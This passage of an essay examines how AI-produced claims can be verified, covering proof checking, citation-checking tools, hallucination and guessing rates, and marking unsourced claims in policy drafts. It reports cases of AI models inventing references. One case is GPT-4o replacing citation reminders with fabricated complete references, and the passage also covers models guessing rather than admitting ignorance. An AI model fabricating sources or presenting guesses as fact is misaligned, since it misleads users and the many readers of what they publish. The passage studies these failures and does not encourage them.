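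Some claims are even easier to test than a proof. Around 1997, the US National Security Agency (NSA) generated the "seeds" that determine the elliptic curves in a widely used standard for digital signatures, and never explained where they came from. Critics worried that the agency had picked seeds that gave curves only it could break. Cryptographers had heard that Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the original text.

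Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) shows that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda wrote his own program to reproduce the result before announcing it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The Anthropic team gave the prize to charity.

A coincidence is out of the question. Each seed is 160 bits long, so there are 2^160 possible seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26. Even if the generator offered a thousand candidates (about 2^10) for every second, the chance that an unrelated seed would be among them is about

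2^26 × 2^10 / 2^160 = 2^−124

which is less than 1 in 10^37. Anyone can run the program, so nobody needs to trust Claude, Anthropic or Valsorda. The program does leave one thing unexplained. It produces about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and Valsorda says that he found no good reason for the missing half.

### Who deserves the credit

Checking a proof in Lean or rerunning a program cannot show whose ideas a result depends on. The Yang–Mills committee accepted the proof but found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. Someone who repeats that "AI proved it" is therefore right that the theorem has been proved, but misleads people about where the proof came from.

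Credit can be harder to settle than correctness. In September 2026, a dispute broke out over the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on them and says he got no answer, though he accused nobody. OpenAI denies that its staff or AI agents saw the work early. Outsiders can check the mathematics without OpenAI's help, but they would need its records to settle the dispute.

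A release can also gain authority from famous people who have not vouched for its contents. Aaronson noted that OpenAI had published its October papers on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that the same group had begun its first statement by telling AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. The group's recommendation concerned how to publish the papers, so it was not evidence that the theorems were true.

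### Where nobody can run a proof checker

Checking is harder without a tool like Lean, as physics shows. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, notes that the field has "fuzzier notions of proof". Models had scored poorly on some leading physics tests, but when he and his colleagues had physicists at Yale mark the answers again, they found that many of the tests were faulty. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a set of unpublished problems on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored nearly 90%. Some of its supposed mistakes turned out to be errors in the human solutions. If an expert disagrees with an AI and neither has a decisive test, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong.

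Doctors are often in that position. A biopsy can settle some diagnoses, but it costs money, takes time and carries risks, and many conditions have no such test. The specialists who rated the sepsis treatments could say which ones they thought best, but could not prove it. The nearest thing to Valsorda's program is a second doctor who examines the patient without seeing the AI's answer. Two people who run Lean on the same file should get the same result even if one knows what the other found, but a second doctor who has read the AI's suggestion may simply follow it.

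Police assessments have a similar limit, since nobody can rerun a football match to see whether a ban was necessary. But a forecast of disorder usually rests on claims about the past, and many of those are easy to check. A fixture list, for example, would have shown whether the West Ham match took place. West Midlands Police could have required someone outside the drafting team to confirm each such fact from its original source before the report was signed. The safety group would still have had to rely on the officers' judgement about the risk, but that judgement would have been based on events that had happened.

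## What an AI model could do for a user with a large audience

West Midlands Police could have checked the past events in its report before anyone signed it. An AI model could do some of that checking earlier, while it drafts. For example, a civil servant might ask an AI assistant for a policy paper with 67 references, the number in South Africa's withdrawn draft. If a ministry publishes the paper, the civil servant becomes a high-reach user, meaning someone whose statements many people see or rely on, such as an official, academic, judge or journalist.

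### How accurate 67 references need to be

A single invented reference can discredit a whole paper, so what matters is the chance that the paper contains none. If each reference has a probability p of being false, independently of the others, that chance is

(1 − p)^67

| Share of references that are false | Average number in a paper with 67 | Chance that the paper has none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 | 3% |
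| 1.9% | 1.3 | 27% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 94% |

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites the 1.9% figure, which Zhao and colleagues estimated for references in papers posted in 2025 on SSRN, an archive used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. The estimate covers all authors, including those who never used AI. Even if a ministry got its error rate down to 0.1%, it would publish about three papers a year with a false reference if it issued 50 such papers.

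Errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose an assistant looks up its sources for half of the papers it writes and makes no mistakes in those, but writes the other half from memory and gets 10% of the references wrong. Its overall error rate is still 5%, but half of its papers have no false references and the rest have nearly seven each. An official who knows only the average can infer very little about the accuracy of the paper she is reading.

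### Looking up every reference

A model is poor at recognising false references from memory. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) used 3,356 references, of which 467 were invented or substantially wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, caught 120 of the 467 when it could not look anything up, and 378 when it used the paper's lookup system, also called CiteAnchor. It wrongly flagged 54 genuine references in each case.

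CiteAnchor extracts the title, authors and identifiers from a reference and identifies it as a paper, book or web page. It searches scholarly databases first, and runs a general web search only if they return no plausible match. It then compares the reference with the record it finds, field by field. If the database entry has no year, CiteAnchor treats the reference's year as unconfirmed rather than wrong. It also allows for different dates on a preprint and its published version.

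Other checkers raise far more false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The table applies results from both studies to a paper like the South African draft, with six false references and 61 genuine ones. The studies used different references, so the comparison between them is rough.

| Checker | Study | False references flagged, out of 6 | Genuine references flagged, out of 61 |
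|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna from memory | Tong and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | Tong and colleagues | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | Tong and colleagues | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 3.3 | 17.2 |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 5.8 | 30.9 |

*CiteAudit* (Shi et al., 2026) also reports that earlier commercial and open-source tools struggled to catch false references without rejecting real ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute the false alarms to incomplete databases and to errors in extracting references from PDFs. An assistant that checks its own references as it writes would avoid the extraction errors because it already has the references as text.

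A flagged reference often needs to be repaired rather than deleted. Tong and colleagues could trace 252 of 423 faulty references to a real work, and in 185 of those only the listed authors were wrong. They could not clearly match the other 171 to any single work. CiteAnchor proposes a correction only when the evidence points to one work, and in 74.7% of cases it either corrected the reference properly or rightly made no change. A merely plausible replacement can add another false claim, and the civil servant would get a paper that looked repaired but cited a real study for a sentence it might not support.

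CiteAnchor examines only the reference, not the sentence that cites it. To check whether a source supports the sentence, an assistant has to open the source and compare the relevant passage with the sentence. Reading the abstract is not enough, since the plainest warning in the bixonimania preprint was in the body. Showing the official the passage helps her judge for herself, but passages can also mislead, as they misled some of the dermatology physicians.

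A ministry's policy papers also cite statutes, statistics and other governments' reports, but of the 423 faulty references, 388 purported to be academic papers and four to be books. A checker's high score on academic references is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle those other sources.

Conference organisers have good reason to screen references automatically. Badalova and Mayr note that organisers of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 already accepted papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which describes another checking tool, concludes that human scrutiny alone cannot keep up. But these checks catch errors after the author has submitted the paper. If the assistant ran them before delivering its draft, the official would never see most of the invented references.

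### Leaving a gap instead of guessing

When the search finds no source for a sentence, the assistant can leave a gap or supply a reference that merely sounds right. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures a similar tendency with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that initially covered 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly. In most of the rest, the model admits that it does not know.

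In autumn 2026 the firm published rates for four leading models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The last two columns below are hypothetical and assume that the assistant can find no source for ten of the 67 sentences, and that it fills those gaps as often as it guesses on the test.

| Model | Guessing rate | Invented references in ten gaps | Chance that it invents none |
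|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 5.9 | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 1.1 | 31% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 0.4 | 66% |

The test measures what models recall, and an assistant that searches first will have fewer gaps to fill. Still, the models differ so much that the choice of product could matter more than anything the official does afterwards.

A model can know little and still have a low guessing rate. In a table from September 2026, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would score 0% and be useless. A model that knows a lot can also guess often. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, more than any other model at the time, but guessed on 86% of the rest. It therefore answered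 about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 6%.

Companies can reduce guessing when they try. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. One difficulty is that most tests reward lucky guesses and do not penalise wrong ones. In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the score and not guessing counts for 5%. Those weights favour honesty, since a model that does not know 40% of the answers and gets one guess in ten right would gain 0.4 points for accuracy by always guessing and lose 5 for guessing. But cutting the guessing rate from 59% to 4% would add less than three points out of 100, which a company could also gain by improving the model at something else.

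Companies' own figures also need care. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. If those rates applied to each reference, the revision would raise the chance of a clean paper from 6% to 26%. Artificial Analysis's 51% is for the same model, but it covers only hard questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

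The civil servant needs to see where sources are missing. Jeff Hancock couldn't see this, because GPT-4o had replaced his reminders to add citations with complete references. A better assistant would have left the reminders in place. Finding ten missing sources, or rewriting the sentences that need them, might take the civil servant a day, far less than South Africa lost when it withdrew a published draft.

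### Marks that stay with the sentence

If the assistant mentions its doubts only in the chat window, they are lost when the official copies the draft. Colours and pop-up notes can be lost too, just as a screenshot of a picture loses its signed credentials. A warning written into the sentence is harder to lose. In the US health report, the asthma claim might have read, "An estimated 25–40% of mild cases are overprescribed [NO SOURCE FOUND]." Someone would have had to knowingly delete the warning before publication.

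An AI assistant should mark claims in a draft to show whether it read the source and found support, found the source but could not read it, or found nothing. Ordinary hedging does not give the user this information. OpenAI suggests that its models express doubt with phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", which suit a conversation. But in a policy paper, "may reduce emissions" could mean that scientists are unsure, that the effect depends on funding, or that the assistant never opened the study.

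If a model marks only the unchecked claims, readers may take every unmarked sentence as checked, including sentences that an official adds later. Marking all 67 references would avoid this but clutter the page. An editor could also copy a "checked" mark to a new claim. The mark is safer if it includes something a reader can test, such as a page number or a short quotation from the source.

Any mark can be lost when a text is rewritten. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had AI models pass texts to one another, expressions of doubt were among the first details to disappear. A minister's adviser may lose the marks in one step by asking a chatbot to condense the paper to two pages.

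Such marks have been proposed for policy papers and are not a standard feature of chatbots. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behaviour, already allows something similar. When a model is unsure about a large part of its answer, it may put a qualifier beside the doubtful part or at the end. In a text that others will copy, a qualifier is of little use unless it is beside the claim.

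### Warnings that people stop reading

People learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong or always the same, which is called warning fatigue. At the error rates that Badalova and Mayr measured, RefChecker would flag about 37 of the 67 references, including nearly all six false ones. An official who looked up five of the flagged references at random would have a 39% chance of finding nothing wrong, and might reasonably stop checking. CiteAnchor would give her about six flags, of which about five would be right.

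General warnings did not lead people to edit AI drafts more in the studies by Röttger and colleagues and by Hazra and colleagues. More specific information may work better, since the dermatology physicians mostly resisted wrong answers when they judged that the citations did not support those answers.

The assistant could therefore end with a short list of what to verify before signing, specific enough to act on. For the civil servant's paper, it might read:

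- References 14 and 39: no record in any database searched.
- Reference 22: the study exists, but only the abstract was available.
- Section 3, the figure of 25–40%: the cited study does not contain it.
- Section 5, the quotation from a judgment: compare it with the official text.

Such a list helps the official spend time where it is most useful, whereas a spot check of a few random references could easily miss the false ones. The list also has to reach whoever signs the paper, who may never see the chat. If one had come with the South African draft, the minister would have had to decide whether to publish anyway. The drafter could delete the list, so a ministry would need to require one with every paper.

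An experiment could test this by giving officials drafts with a general warning, marks in the text, or a list at the end, and comparing how many errors remain when they sign. The count should include errors the assistant did not flag, because people who check a list of four items may check everything else less carefully.

Commercial pressure discourages caveats, since they annoy people. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present the reduction of unnecessary caveats in a March 2026 ChatGPT update as an improvement. Fewer caveats are probably better when someone asks about dinner, but a company that removes them across the board also removes some from policy papers.

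### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long statements of how their models should behave. In March 2026, OpenAI described its Model Spec as a target rather than a description of how its models already behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how closely the models follow it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that training may not produce everything they describe.

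The two documents mostly agree on uncertainty. OpenAI ranks a model's possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It wants models to express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high. It also counts false precision as a fault, so a model unsure how many large animals died out in the last ice age should say "over 100", not "127". Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even if it disagrees with an official body. The assistant should therefore tell the civil servant when the evidence contradicts her ministry's position.

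Both companies also consider some omissions dishonest. OpenAI's rule against lying covers deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. An assistant would break that rule if it knew it had opened only 57 of the 67 references and handed over the list without saying so. Askell and colleagues distinguish a strong duty not to deceive from a weaker duty to volunteer information. By their standard too, a reference list that looks complete could create a false impression even if every sentence around it were true.

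Users can relax some of these defaults. OpenAI classes its rule on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, which a user can override even implicitly, so the civil servant could ask for a copy without caveats. The assistant could then state its doubts in its reply instead of in the document. It should still not invent references to fill gaps, unless she has explicitly asked for fiction.

Askell and colleagues are mostly concerned with Claude's own influence. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, they want it to be wary of promoting its views and of making everyone's opinions alike. They also treat widespread harm as worse than local harm, which is a reason to take extra care with a text that many people will read. OpenAI's list of risks from its models includes damaging errors that social media may amplify. Neither document sets a separate standard for users with a large audience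 in its passages on honesty, uncertainty and harm. OpenAI updated its document on 18 August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update could help when an official asks for a citation to prove a claim that no study supports.

### Whether officials should get a more careful model

The argument for treating users with large audiences differently starts with how many people an error reaches. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different people send the same message, and choosing the response that works best across all of them. If all 1,000 ask for a policy paper, and 999 show it to five readers each while the last publishes it to a million under a ministry's name, that last user accounts for 99.5% of the readers. Her readers are also less likely to check it, because the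 ministry's name suggests that somebody already has.

OpenAI already varies its models' behaviour for users aged 13 to 17, under principles introduced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Those principles mainly protect the users themselves, whereas extra care when answering officials would protect people who never see the conversation.

Askell and colleagues note that Claude typically cannot verify users' identities, and that people sometimes pretend to be doctors or security professionals to obtain dangerous information. Lying is less of a worry here, since a user who falsely claimed to be a minister would only get more checking. The greater difficulty is that real officials have no reason to mention their job.

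The person who types the request is often not the person with the audience. In Birmingham the request came from a member of police staff, in New Jersey from a law school intern and in Mississippi from a law clerk. The two suspended South African officials worked under a minister who did not know. Of the people known to have typed the request in these cases, Hancock came closest to having a large audience himself, but he was drafting for an attorney general. A system that recognised famous people would have missed most of these errors.

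To do better, a company would have to work out each user's employer, role and likely audience. It would be profiling everyone to find the few with large audiences, and a leaked list would reveal which judges and ministers consult chatbots. OpenAI's principles commit it to protecting its users' privacy.

Experts might also resent the extra caution. Askell and colleagues warn against "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults. An epidemiologist who is reminded to consult an expert about epidemiology may switch to a product without such reminders and lose the reference checks as well.

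Fairness is also a reason to check references for every user. A patient who looks up her own medicine needs a real source as much as a health minister does, even if her mistake affects only her. If checking were expensive, a company might have to reserve it for texts that reach many people, but it appears to be cheap, so it is hard to justify checking references for officials and not for patients. Tong and colleagues estimate that CiteAnchor makes about 71% fewer paid searches than CiteAudit and saves about $25 on 3,356 references, which implies a cost of about 20 cents for 67 references, not counting the cost of running the model.

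Marks in the text and lists of points to verify before signing slow the reader down, so they are harder to justify for every user. Someone planning a holiday, for example, does not want such a list.

### Caution that depends on the document

The assistant could base its caution on the purpose of the text, which is often clear from the request. A policy paper, a court filing and a letter to a patient all need sources that somebody has opened, whoever asks for them. OpenAI's rules already take purpose into account. A model may invent unemployment figures for a satirical article, because no reader expects them to be true, but the same figures in a policy paper would deceive readers.

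This approach needs no profile of the user and works the same way for an intern and a minister. If the purpose is unclear, the assistant can ask where the text will go. OpenAI advises its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to state an assumption when a question would waste time. Here the words "policy paper" make the purpose clear enough, so the assistant could note that it has assumed the ministry will publish the text. If the official replies that she only wants ideas for a meeting, the assistant can leave out the marks.

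A ministry could also set the rules itself, since organisations that build on these models can give them standing instructions. It could, for example, require its own assistant never to cite a source that it has not opened. This would work without anyone having to guess who the user was, but people could still use other tools, as the intern in New Jersey did.

An assistant can also easily miss a text's purpose when the user asks for it in pieces. Hancock requested one short paragraph at a time, and an assistant may not be able to tell from such requests that the result will become sworn evidence. Some texts change purpose after the assistant has finished, as when an official's private notes end up in a draft law.

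The question about Maccabi Tel Aviv's earlier matches in Britain probably gave no hint that the answer would reach a safety committee, so a rule to take extra care with policy papers or chief constables would not have applied. Copilot would have had to tell anyone who asked, whether a football fan or a police force, that it had found no record of a match against West Ham.
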